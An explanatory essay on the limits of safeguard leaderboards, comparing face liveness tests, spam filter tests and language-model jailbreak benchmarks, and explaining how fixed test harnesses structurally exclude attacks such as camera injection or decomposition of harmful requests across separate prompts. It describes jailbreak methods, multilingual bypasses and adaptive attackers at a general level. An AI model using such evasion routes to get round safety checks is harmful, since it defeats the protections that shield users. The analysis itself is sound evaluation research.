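# Attacks that AI safeguard leaderboards cannot measure

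## What does a safeguard leaderboard measure?

AI safeguards are technical measures to stop people from misusing a system. A bank that opens accounts online may use a face liveness check, which is meant to distinguish a living customer from a photo or a mask. A social media company filters its users' posts. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, train them to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters on their inputs and outputs. A safeguard leaderboard is a public table that ranks competing products or models by their score on one standardized test. Each test has a fixed setup that cannot deliver some kinds of attack, so a product can rank first without being tested against them.

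Governments, industry groups, nonprofits and companies all publish these tables. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face software from anywhere in the world, free of charge. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) describes the tests as black-box, meaning NIST runs a product without looking inside it. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), the programme runs continuously, and vendors in several tracks may submit a new version every four months. For language models, the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a table in July 2026 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for people choosing between them, introduced another in December (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

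MLCommons, an industry consortium, says its jailbreak benchmark is for developers, researchers, regulators and the public. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a language model give help that it would otherwise refuse. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* adds purchasers to that audience, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could require a minimum level of protection in public procurement. These readers need different things from a leaderboard. A developer can look up which attacks got through and repair the product, but a procurement officer mostly sees a rank and has to decide whether the top product is safe to buy.

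### From submission to rank

Suppose a laboratory wants to rank liveness checks. It collects pictures of real people in front of a camera and pictures of people holding up photographs or wearing masks, then labels each picture genuine or an attack. Vendors submit their software, and every product gets the same pictures in the same way and returns a number for how likely each picture is to be an attack. The laboratory compares these numbers with the labels to calculate each product's error rate, then ranks the products by that rate.

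*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) describes how NIST tests software that detects attacks in face images. Vendors send compiled software libraries, which NIST links to its own test program and runs on images kept on its own computers. The software gives each image a score from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack). If a product fails to process an image, NIST assigns a score of +1 and treats the image as a detected attack. Such failures therefore don't hurt a product's results on attack images, but they count as false alarms on genuine ones.

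A test of language models has the same parts. The items are written requests, which other software sends to the model through a programming interface. The output is a written reply, so a person or a program, often another model, has to judge whether the reply gave the forbidden help.

The harness is the fixed apparatus of a test: what the tester feeds in, through which interface, what the product may see, and how the tester scores the output. Two tests can share their items and still differ in everything else. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* gives an example using HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. One Stanford leaderboard sends the unmodified requests to the model and grades the replies with its own safety classifier. The original HarmBench evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and uses a different classifier as judge. A model that refuses every plain request but complies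 with wrapped ones would do well in the first harness and badly in the second, though both scores would be labelled HarmBench.

The top rank in any of these tables means only that the other entries did worse. For one type of attack in NIST's test, the top-ranked product missed 62% of the attacks when NIST set it to reject 1% of genuine images.

### The attacker in the test

Each test assumes a particular kind of attacker. A threat model states what that attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, a liveness test built on printed photos assumes someone who wants to pass as another person, has a picture of that person, and can stand in front of the camera. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI, recommends that developers state their assumptions, including which threat actors they considered, next to the requirement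 that a safeguard has to meet.

A threat class is a group of attacks that use the same route into a system. Holding up a printed photo and wearing a silicone mask differ a good deal in cost and effort, but both go through the camera. They belong to the same class, presentation attacks, in which the attacker shows a false or altered biometric to the sensor. An injection attack takes a different route, bypassing the camera by feeding false biometric data into the system behind the sensor.

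Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the target. The tester fixes static attacks, such as a list of prompts or a folder of pictures, in advance. An adaptive attacker watches what the target does and revises the attack. Static attacks are useful for ranking because every product faces the same attacks and the tester can repeat the run next year. However, they represent only an attacker who never learns from the results. FAR.AI based its headline figures on a low-effort attacker and reported that for some models an expert who could learn from results found about ten times as many reusable jailbreaks.

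Some publishers try to include adaptive attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by a security company, draws on competitions in which people attack anonymous models for prize money and adapt their attacks as they go. But when the company stores those attacks and runs them against a later model, they are static, because the attackers adapted them to the models in the competition.

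### How much of the system is in the test

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists several layers of protection around a language model. Developers filter the data before training, train the model further afterwards, monitor its use, and control who gets access. A tester has to decide which of these layers to leave in place.

Component-level evaluation tests one part of a system alone, such as a classifier given stored inputs. System-level evaluation tests whether an attacker can reach the goal against the whole deployed system, by any route within stated limits. Many tests fall between the two. According to OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, MLCommons' general safety benchmark can test a model with or without its moderation filters. Including the filters brings the test closer to what users encounter, but the attacker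 can still act only through the prompt.

A single leaderboard can test some models together with their surrounding protections and others alone. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, with whatever protections run there. It tests open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. The company says it does this because a motivated attacker would encounter each kind of model this way, which seems right, since a person who downloads a model can run it without the classifiers.

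A component score can also make a system look worse than it is. To get into someone's account, a mask has to pass the liveness check and also look enough like the account holder for the face recognition software to accept it. The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), therefore has a separate measure for the full system, the share of impostor attacks that end in acceptance. ("Full system" is narrower there than system-level evaluation as defined above, because the standard considers only attacks at the capture device.)

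### Error rates and thresholds

A liveness check can go wrong in two ways, and the standard gives each a rate:

- APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of presentation attacks that the check accepts as genuine.
- BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of genuine presentations that the check rejects as attacks.

APCER is roughly a measure of security, and BPCER of how often the check inconveniences honest customers.

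The product's raw output is a score, so somebody has to choose a threshold T and reject everything that scores T or more. BPCER is then the number of genuine presentations scoring at or above T, divided by all genuine presentations. APCER is the number of attacks scoring below T, divided by all attacks. Here is an invented product, with scores from 0 to 1, facing 100 real customers and 100 people who hold up a photo:

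| Threshold | Customers rejected | Attacks accepted | BPCER | APCER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 20 | 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 25 | 1% | 25% |

The software is the same in all three rows. Raising the threshold turns away fewer customers but lets in more attackers, and lowering it does the reverse. A vendor could advertise an APCER of 2% by changing one setting, without having to mention the 20 customers turned away.

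Now suppose a rival product, at its default setting, rejects 9 customers and accepts 6 attacks, while the first product, at 0.5, rejects 4 and accepts 10. We can't tell from these numbers which is better, because the first vendor might match the rival's numbers by lowering its threshold a little. So the tester fixes one rate for every product and reports the other. For example, suppose the tester adjusts each product until it rejects exactly 1 customer in 100. If the first product then accepts 25 attacks and the rival accepts 40, the first product is better at that setting.

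Which error rate to fix depends on the use. NIST reports APCER with BPCER fixed at 1% for uses such as automated border gates, where queues matter. It reports BPCER with APCER fixed at 1% for uses such as bank accounts, where fraud is expensive. The rankings can differ between these two measures. For one type of impersonation attack in the test that Ngan and colleagues ran, an entry from the company iProov ranked first when NIST fixed APCER but was not in the top ten when NIST fixed BPCER.

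Language models have the same trade-off, but no visible setting controls it. A model that refused every request would block every attack but be useless. Artificial Analysis therefore combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

The usual figure for language models is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get past a safeguard under a stated scoring rule. The rate depends a lot on that rule. In one of Gray Swan's competitions, people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, got through at least once. Either number could accurately be called an attack success rate. The successful participants averaged about 133 breaks each, so the result also depends heavily on who takes part.

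Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rates in many published comparisons measure different quantities, and that the evidence often does not support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer.

Even when everyone counts the same way, an average can hide a weakness. In an ISO/IEC example with ten kinds of fake, one system catches every attack of nine kinds and none of the tenth, for an overall detection rate of 90%. Another catches 85% of each kind. The first has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth kind gets in every time. The standard therefore defines APCER separately for each kind of fake. When it needs one figure for attackers of a given capability, it uses the highest APCER among the kinds they could produce.

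### What follows from a score

A score measures how a product performed on the attacks that the tester ran. Its performance on any other attack, even a similar one, cannot be inferred from that score. ISO/IEC caution that error rates measured with one set of fakes cannot be assumed to apply to a different set, and that another laboratory may get different rates with the same kind of fake. MLCommons gave a similar warning about an early version of its safety benchmark: "Performing well on the benchmark does not mean that your model is safe".

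The gap is wider for a different threat class. Suppose the vendor of the invented liveness check sells two versions. One also verifies that the picture came from the camera, and the other accepts any picture. An injection attack might fail against the first and succeed every time against the second. If a test gives both versions the same stored photos and no camera to check, they would get the same scores and the same rank.

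## Why do standardized tests leave out whole classes of attack?

The two versions of the liveness check would still tie if the laboratory added a million more stored photos. The test doesn't include a camera, so no photo can reveal whether a product checks for a camera. This is a structural exclusion, meaning that the test leaves out a threat class because its harness cannot represent it. An attack can also be missing because nobody has added it yet, which is a sampling gap. The tester can fill a sampling gap by adding new items but would have to change the harness to fix a structural exclusion.

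### A spam filter test

Suppose a test of spam filters consists of 10,000 stored messages, each labeled "spam" or "not spam". The tester gives the filter each message on its own and compares the filter's answer with the label. If spammers start misspelling a word in a new way, the tester can collect a few hundred messages with the misspelling, label them and add them to the test without changing anything else.

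Someone might run a fraud from ten accounts, each sending one message that looks ordinary, so that only the connection between the accounts reveals the fraud. Adding the ten messages to the folder wouldn't test whether a product can detect it, because ten honest customers could have sent the same texts. A product that tracks accounts, and would stop this fraud in real use, gets the same score as one that doesn't track them. To include the fraud, the tester would have to add accounts and a history to the harness, and vendors would have to adapt their filters to receive them.

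If any test harness passes a product the same input for an attack as for an honest situation, the product has no basis for treating them differently. So no set of test items run through that harness can separate the products that would stop the attack in real use from those that would not.

Real spam tests have come close to the invented one. NIST ran a spam track at its text retrieval conference, TREC. *TREC 2005 Spam Track* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) describes a classification command that read a file containing exactly one email. Messages arrived in order, and filters could learn from earlier ones. But according to the documentation of dbacl, an open-source text classifier, the messages were all addressed to a single person, so the test could not have included a fraud visible only across many people's mailboxes.

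In the 2005 spam filter test, the simulated user corrected every mistake immediately. The organisers later wanted to know how filters cope when corrections come late, which they could not test by adding new messages. They wrote a separate test, described in Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007), in which the filter received the right answer only after classifying about 1,000 further messages.

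Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gives an older example from banking. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and traced almost all of it to mistakes in how banks built, installed and ran their systems, and almost none to attacks on the mathematics. More cipher tests would not have found those mistakes, because they don't examine how banks use the ciphers.

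### Faults that new items can repair

People often discuss structural exclusion together with three other faults, which need different repairs:

| Fault | Example in the spam test | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural exclusion | The fraud runs across ten accounts | A different harness |
| Sampling gap | Nobody has added the new misspelling | More messages |
| Leakage | A vendor trained its filter on the test's own messages | Fresh messages, kept secret |
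| Ageing | The messages are ten years old | Regular replacement |

A sampling gap can matter a lot. Gaikwad sent 75 harmful requests from HarmBench to a small open-weight model in English and got no unsafe replies. Machine translations of the same requests into five other languages produced 35 unsafe replies in 375 attempts, though the exact rate is uncertain because another model labelled the replies. Gaikwad calls the problem a "threat-model coverage gap" and compares it to the cash machines. The two cases differ by the criterion above, because a request in Yoruba goes through the same interface as a request in English and anyone can add it to the test now.

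It is harder to establish whether test prompts have leaked into a model's training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless. The model with the best overall accuracy correctly labeled 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into its training data. However, many of the new prompts were disguised as business or research requests, so they may have been harder to classify. In either case, the test harness could send the new prompts to the models, so the result is not evidence that the test's design excludes a class of attack.

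Leakage also changes rankings less than one might expect. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the results of 47 public models on four tests of general ability with their results on paraphrases of the same questions. A model that had memorized a question should do better on the original wording. No model moved more than three places when ranked by the paraphrases, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.997. If leakage raises every model's score by about the same amount, the order doesn't change. It can change when one developer gains more than the rest. A model deliberately trained on the answers to a mathematics test fell 17 places on the paraphrased version. These were older models, and none of the tests concerned safeguards, so a vendor that trains on a public set of attacks might still gain on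 its rivals.

Checks for leakage also go out of date, because a test that is clean today may turn up in a later web crawl (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). The attacks in a test age too. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed filter that faced three categories of threat for which no public benchmark existed. The filter's developers could build test sets for them, so these were sampling gaps that had opened over time. The gap is structural when the product itself changes. If the email service in the example starts letting users share documents, adding new messages to the test won't cover that route.

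### Where the limits of a harness come from

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their designers had defined in advance. According to the paper, designers mostly choose prompts that make measurement easy. What is easy to measure depends on several practical requirements, most of them sensible on their own.

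One reason is that the tests must be repeatable, which excludes adaptive attackers. It also excludes attacks that a product could recognise only from live information, because that information changes over time. According to Egressif's *Spam filtering*, the TREC toolkit gave filters no network access during a test, so a filter could not check whether someone else had reported the sender an hour earlier.

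A leaderboard also needs one interface for all its entrants. Cormack, who coordinated the TREC track, required every filter to implement the same five commands: start, classify a message, learn from a good message, learn from spam, and finish. A filter that also used login records would have had no command for receiving them. Because a shared interface carries only what every entrant can use, it tends to exclude attacks that show up in signals only some products collect.

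Automatic scoring lets a tester grade thousands of outputs overnight, but only if success or failure is visible in each output. It tends to exclude harm that appears later, somewhere else, or only when many outputs are combined. In a decomposition attack, for example, someone spreads misuse over separate requests that each look harmless alone. A program that grades the replies one at a time would mark them all safe. This kind of scoring is common. Of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates.

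Cost discourages testers from including attacks that need skilled people or physical equipment. A set of 1,000 prompts can be written once and reused on every product, but an expert has to attack each product separately, so expert testing costs ten times as much for fifty products as for five. FAR.AI gives cost as its reason for leaving adaptive attacks out of its leaderboard.

Testers are also limited by what they are able and allowed to do. An outside laboratory can run a vendor's liveness software, but it usually can't open real bank accounts under false names or create a network of fake profiles on a live platform without breaking the law or the terms of service. It also can't inspect the operator's records, where a fraud across accounts would show up. Tests therefore tend to leave out attacks on the live service, including attacks on its staff and its account recovery procedures. Testers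 often build a replica instead, but an attack that depends on something missing from the replica can't happen there. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks that test the behavior of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with software tools. Of these benchmarks, 34 run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and 26 restrict the agent's tools.

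Finally, publishing a leaderboard's test items makes it easier for other researchers to check, but also gives attackers a collection of working attacks. A tester may therefore leave out the most effective ones. By the criterion above, this is usually a sampling gap, because the tester could add those attacks and keep them secret. It becomes a structural gap when delivering a class of attack would require a working attack tool and the tester decides not to build one.

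The two reviews report how common predefined risks, pass/fail scoring and sandboxes are, but not why designers chose them. The claim that these choices exclude certain attacks is a deduction from how a harness works. I infer the roles of legal access and the danger of publication from the tester's position, but I would be surprised if those roles were small.

### What ranking adds

A ranking gives developers a reason to work on whatever it scores. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* notes that developers often use benchmark scores to decide on funding and research. Suppose a vendor has ten engineers, with five defending against each of two routes of attack. If a leaderboard tests only one route, the vendor can raise its rank by moving four engineers to that route from the other. Its score goes up, but the product is now easier to break, because an attacker can choose the route that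 only one engineer is working on.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

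- Regressional: picking the highest score also picks up luck and measurement error.
- Extremal: the score tracked the goal among ordinary cases but stops doing so at the extremes.
- Causal: the person using the score intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal.
- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, act on the score.

The vendor with ten engineers belongs under the adversarial heading, since it wants a high rank and the leaderboard's readers want security.

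How severe the effect of Goodhart's law is depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If very large discrepancies are common enough that ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of G, a higher M goes with a lower G among the highest scorers. Nobody can tell from a leaderboard alone which case applies, because an untested attack route affects G but not M.

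The clearest measurement of uneven investment comes from cars. *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports on tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars in crash tests. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Thirteen manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles. The institute later took seven small SUVs with the top rating, "good", and crashed them on the passenger's side, which it had never rated. On that side, one would have been rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst one, the structure pushed 13 inches further into the passenger's side than into the driver's.

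The institute also crashed two of the seven models on the passenger's side in an older test, which uses a wider part of the front, and both did well. Manufacturers sell many of these models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that older test on the other side of the car. So protection was more even where somebody tested both sides. Seven models are a small sample, cars are somewhat asymmetrical, and the institute had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side. The results also don't show that protection on the passenger's side got worse, only that it missed out on improvements.

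*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. In the researchers' own experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test drawn from similar data. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that one automatic method for improving AI agents made strong gains on an initial set of tasks, but the gains carried over weakly or even negatively when new tasks were introduced.

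These studies measure how developers and optimizers adapt to a test, but none of them covers safeguards. The claim that safeguard vendors neglect untested threat classes is therefore plausible but rests on analogy.

### The case for narrow tests

Tests need a fixed scope to rank products. Suppose one team of experts attacks product A for a week by any route it likes, and another team does the same to product B. The first gets in through a careless support desk and the second with a forged picture. Both vendors learn what to repair, but a buyer can't tell which liveness check is better, and next year's teams will try something else. Even people who distrust leaderboards find a common reference point useful. The computer science researchers in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) treated leaderboards as rough filters to narrow down a long list of models.

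Narrow tests can also do measurable good. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), drivers of cars rated good in the driver's-side test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The figure covers all frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, not just the kind in the test. By then the institute had added a passenger's-side test, and nearly every vehicle it tested was earning good ratings on both sides.

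BenchRisk, a method for scoring benchmarks by how well they guard against misleading their users, is compatible with this defence. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) develops the method from 26 language model benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 remedies. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, and remedies reduce one or both. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. MLCommons restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the benchmark gains the difference, 0.56 points. All these values are expert estimates. When five of the researchers scored the same benchmark separately, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies.

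BenchRisk doesn't penalise a benchmark for being narrow, as long as its stated scope is no broader than what its prompts cover. The relevant failure is defining a task more broadly than the test can cover, and 16 of the 26 benchmarks had no safeguards against it. McGregor and colleagues also found that academic researchers publish their data so that others can repeat the work, but this makes it easier for developers to train on the answers.

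This defence of narrow tests therefore holds only when they make narrow claims, and many benchmarks don't meet that condition. Only 34% of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed state which risks they leave out. One of these, a jailbreak benchmark, states that it excludes manipulation over several turns of conversation, so a buyer at least knows to test for that separately.

Tests need a fixed scope, but that need doesn't justify any particular one. The passenger's-side crash test is as repeatable as the driver's-side one, and a spam test with accounts and a history could be repeatable too, at greater expense. Even with a fixed scope, results are comparable only within one test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found that different benchmarks produce contradictory rankings, so a buyer who relies on a single ranking may be relying on its designers'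 choice of harness.

The crash data are also a limited defence of safeguard leaderboards because attackers can choose where to strike. Strengthening one side of a car saves lives even if the other side stays as it was, because drivers don't pick which side hits a tree. When an attacker can pick the route, the benefit of defending one depends on how hard it is to switch to another.

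## What do face liveness tests leave out?

An attacker can target a bank's remote face check in several places besides the camera, but the main international standard for liveness tests covers only attacks at the camera. NIST's September 2023 comparison of liveness software is narrower still, because NIST ran the products on stored pictures.

### From the camera to the decision

Suppose a customer opens a bank account on a phone. The phone's camera takes a picture or a short video, and the bank's app sends it to a server. Liveness software on the server checks whether a living person was in front of the camera. Another program, the feature extractor, turns the face into a list of numbers. A comparison program checks these numbers against those from a picture the bank already trusts, such as a passport photo. The bank's own software then opens the account or refuses, based on the result.

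Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), in *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*, looked for the weak links in systems of this kind. Their scheme has eight points of attack, which *Enhanced Secure Algorithm for Fingerprint Recognition* (2014) lists for a fingerprint reader. For the face check they are:

| Point | Part of the system | What an attacker does there |
| --- | --- | --- |
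| 1 | Camera | Shows it a false or altered face |
| 2 | Link from the camera to the feature extractor | Replaces the camera's picture |
| 3 | Feature extractor | Makes it report false features |
| 4 | Link from the feature extractor to the comparison program | Replaces the features |
| 5 | Comparison program | Makes it report a false match |
| 6 | Database of trusted records | Changes or adds a record |
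| 7 | Link from the database to the comparison program | Changes a record on its way |
| 8 | Link from the comparison program to the bank's software | Changes the final answer |

The liveness check has no number of its own. In the bank example it sits between points 2 and 3, so it still examines a picture that an attacker injects at point 2. Attacks at points 3 to 8 come after the check or go around it, so even a perfect liveness check would not stop them. *Security in biometric systems* (Serratosa, 2020) notes that an attacker who can change the final answer at point 8 makes every earlier protection useless.

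Other versions of the diagram have different numbers of points. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) marks seven. The French standards body AFNOR counted nine in its proposal for a separate ISO/IEC standard on injection, *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). In all these versions, presentation attacks happen at point 1.

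Some attacks don't fit anywhere in the diagram. Serratosa describes attackers who bribe or threaten a legitimate user into completing the check for them. The face is live and belongs to the account holder, so the attacker gets in even though every part of the system works as intended.

The points also differ in how easy they are to reach. Anyone can hold a photo up to a camera. To attack a point beyond the camera, an attacker needs access to the inside of the system and usually some knowledge of how it works, according to *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances*. At a border gate, the government owns the camera and the cable behind it, so point 2 is hard to reach. In a remote check, the camera belongs to the person holding the phone, who may be the attacker. Ngan and colleagues give some mobile phones as an example of devices where nobody can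 guarantee the camera's integrity.

### The scope of the ISO/IEC standard

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard that defines APCER and BPCER, covers only point 1, attacks at the capture device during presentation. ISO/IEC write that "Any other attacks are considered outside the scope of this document." They also exclude "overall system-level security or vulnerability assessment".

According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023), the framework for the whole series, the series does not cover protecting the sensor from modification or replacement, or protecting the communication between the capture equipment and the rest of the system (point 2). A laboratory can therefore follow the standard fully without trying an injection attack.

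This omission reflects a sensible division of labour, in which a committee of biometrics experts can write about masks and leave attacks on the links to network security experts. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* calls presentation attacks a purely biometric weakness that needs its own countermeasures. According to Serratosa, attacks on the links use ordinary techniques for intercepting data, and ordinary defences such as encryption and digital signatures apply.

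The division works well at a border gate but less well on a phone. Encrypting the picture between the phone and the bank protects it from third parties, but doesn't show that it came from the camera. A laboratory that tests only to this standard won't check that, so somebody has to check it separately.

The current edition dates from January 2023 and replaced the 2017 edition. ISO/IEC do not list a wider scope among its main changes, which are a new measure for full-system tests, information about the roles of the people in a test, and technical clarifications.

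### What NIST found in 2023

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 programs from 45 developers on about 21,000 genuine presentations and 20,000 attack presentations in nine categories. All 82 programs tried to detect impersonation, in which the attacker wants to pass as someone else. Only 27 also tried to detect evasion, in which the attacker wants to avoid recognition, for example when entering a casino.

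NIST had planned to keep all the attack types secret, so that vendors would build broad defences instead of tuning their products to the test. After seeing the results, it named the types that several developers could detect well and gave the others only numbers. Here are the impersonation results for single images, with each program set to reject 1% of genuine images:

| Attack type | Attack images | Lowest APCER | Tenth-lowest APCER |
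| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photo print or replay | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Photo print or replay, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | 59% |

Four programs caught every photo in the first row. But every program missed at least 13% of the type 4 attacks, and the tenth-best missed more than half. A program that misses none of 207 silicone mask images could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%, even if each image is an independent trial.

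A program's result on one type of attack is a poor predictor of its result on another. An entry from the company ID R&D was among the ten best for every type in the table. It caught every photo in the first row, but missed 42% of the type 4 attacks and 42% of the type 7 attacks. NIST didn't name those two types, so a bank that chose the program for its perfect photo score couldn't work out how likely it was to face them.

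Detection also depended on what else was in the picture. In the ordinary photo attacks, the edge of the print or tablet and the attacker's hands were usually visible. When NIST used a zoomed-in view without them, error rates rose for all the programs. An entry from Idemia that had missed none of the ordinary photos missed 2.8% of the zoomed-in ones. In the evasion task, where the same images served as attacks, the error rate of one entry from Aware rose from 8% to 31%. Some programs had presumably been relying on the edges or the hands to recognise the attack.

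This effect is large, but NIST could measure it just by changing the images. The zoomed pictures went through the same interface as the others, and every program could process them. Leaving them out would have been a sampling gap.

NIST also found two ways to improve detection within the same test setup. The first was to use video, since some programs did better on a video than on a still from the same recording. With the threshold set to miss 1% of attacks, an entry from Kasikorn Labs rejected 19% of genuine stills but only 2% of genuine videos. However, NIST had only 79 videos of impersonation attacks, and not every program improved. The second was to add up the scores of four of the more accurate programs, which beat the best single program on every type of impersonation attack. Neither method would help with a picture that never came from a camera, because the programs would still be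 examining only the file they receive.

### Why more pictures would not add injection attacks

Ngan and colleagues list four things the test does not cover: injection attacks, checks that ask the user to do something, checks that use special hardware, and live capture. Only the first is a type of attack, while the other three concern which defences a product may use and how users interact with it.

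The design of NIST's test harness excludes injection attacks. A program receives an image or a video and, for a video, its frame rate and dimensions. It has no contact with a camera, a phone or an app, so a product that inspects the capture path in real use cannot do so in the test.

Suppose NIST had tried to include injection by adding files. An injected picture can be an unaltered recording of the real customer, so NIST could have copied its 21,218 genuine still images and labelled the copies "injected". A program would give each copy the same score as the original, because the files are identical. Set to reject 1% of the genuine images, it would reject 1% of the copies and accept the other 99%. In general, the miss rate on the copies is

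APCER = 1 − BPCER,

whatever the program does with the picture. All 82 programs would tie at 99%, including any that stop every injection attack in real use.

A test that uses stored files could cover part of the injection problem. Attackers may inject deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered videos of a face, and some deepfakes contain visible flaws. NIST could have added deepfake files to test which programs detect these flaws, so their absence is a sampling gap by the criterion in the previous section. Such a test would measure how well a program recognises a fake picture, but not how well a product recognises a false source, which matters more as the pictures improve. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that most published research on injection attacks analyses the picture, and that better deepfakes are making this approach less effective.

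The same paper describes a defence that does not use the picture. Its authors work at Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan that had two entries in NIST's test. Their software sends requests to the camera during a web browser session and measures how it responds. A trained model then estimates whether the camera is a physical device or a program imitating one. The researchers used 32,812 sessions, of which 2,812 were attacks, and kept a fifth of the data for testing. The model's area under the ROC curve was above 0.9, which means it ranks a random genuine session and a random attack correctly more than nine times out of ten. The company collected and labelled the data itself, so other attackers might do better against the detector. The detector could not have changed Verigram's rank in NIST's test, because the test harness has no camera to send requests to.

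Kurmankhojayev and colleagues evaluated their model on stored measurements of the camera's behaviour, whereas NIST stored pictures. A leaderboard could in principle store such measurements too, but each vendor collects different ones, and Verigram's would be useless to a rival whose software makes different requests.

ISO/IEC describe the same difficulty for presentation attacks. Products often have extra sensors, so a database recorded for one system may not suit another. They consider it generally impractical to store and replay several synchronised signals, and conclude that automated testing is often not an option. By that account, stored pictures are a poor way to test many liveness products, even at point 1.

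### Defences that NIST's test could not credit

Some liveness products ask the user to blink or turn their head, then check whether they did. NIST's test could not include this check because it used stored videos, and the people in them could not respond to a program's requests. Other products use infrared light, depth sensors or a flashing screen. NIST's pictures all came from an ordinary colour camera in a fixed position, so they lack the signals these products need.

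These limits can distort a comparison even when no attack is missing from the test. Suppose a vendor's phone has an excellent depth sensor but mediocre image-analysis software. The sensor might catch almost every printed photo, since a photo is flat. But if the vendor submitted only the software, as NIST's rules required, it would rank below a rival with better image analysis and no depth sensor. A buyer using the ranking could then choose the product that was worse at stopping printed photos.

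Leaving out live capture also affects the false alarm rate. The people in NIST's pictures were cooperative, had neutral expressions and stood roughly in the centre of the frame. Customers at home use cheap phones in bad light and sometimes misunderstand the instructions. A product that rejects 1% of NIST's genuine images may therefore reject a much higher share of real customers.

### FaceTec's objections

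In 2022 NIST published a draft plan for testing face liveness software and invited comments. FaceTec, an American company that sells such software, objected in its *NIST FRVT-PAD Commentary* (2022) to the plan's reliance on images collected in advance and on the ISO/IEC standard. The company argued that the test would ignore attacks already in use and make people overconfident in the products that passed.

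FaceTec wanted NIST to capture new data live for each product, and to test the integrity of the camera and of everything between it and the decision. It also suggested offering outside hackers rewards for attacking the products. It pointed out that NIST's digital identity guidelines already required operators to authenticate the sensor before capture and to protect the channel between the sensor and the system that verifies the user. These requirements cover point 2, but the test NIST planned could not show whether a product secured it.

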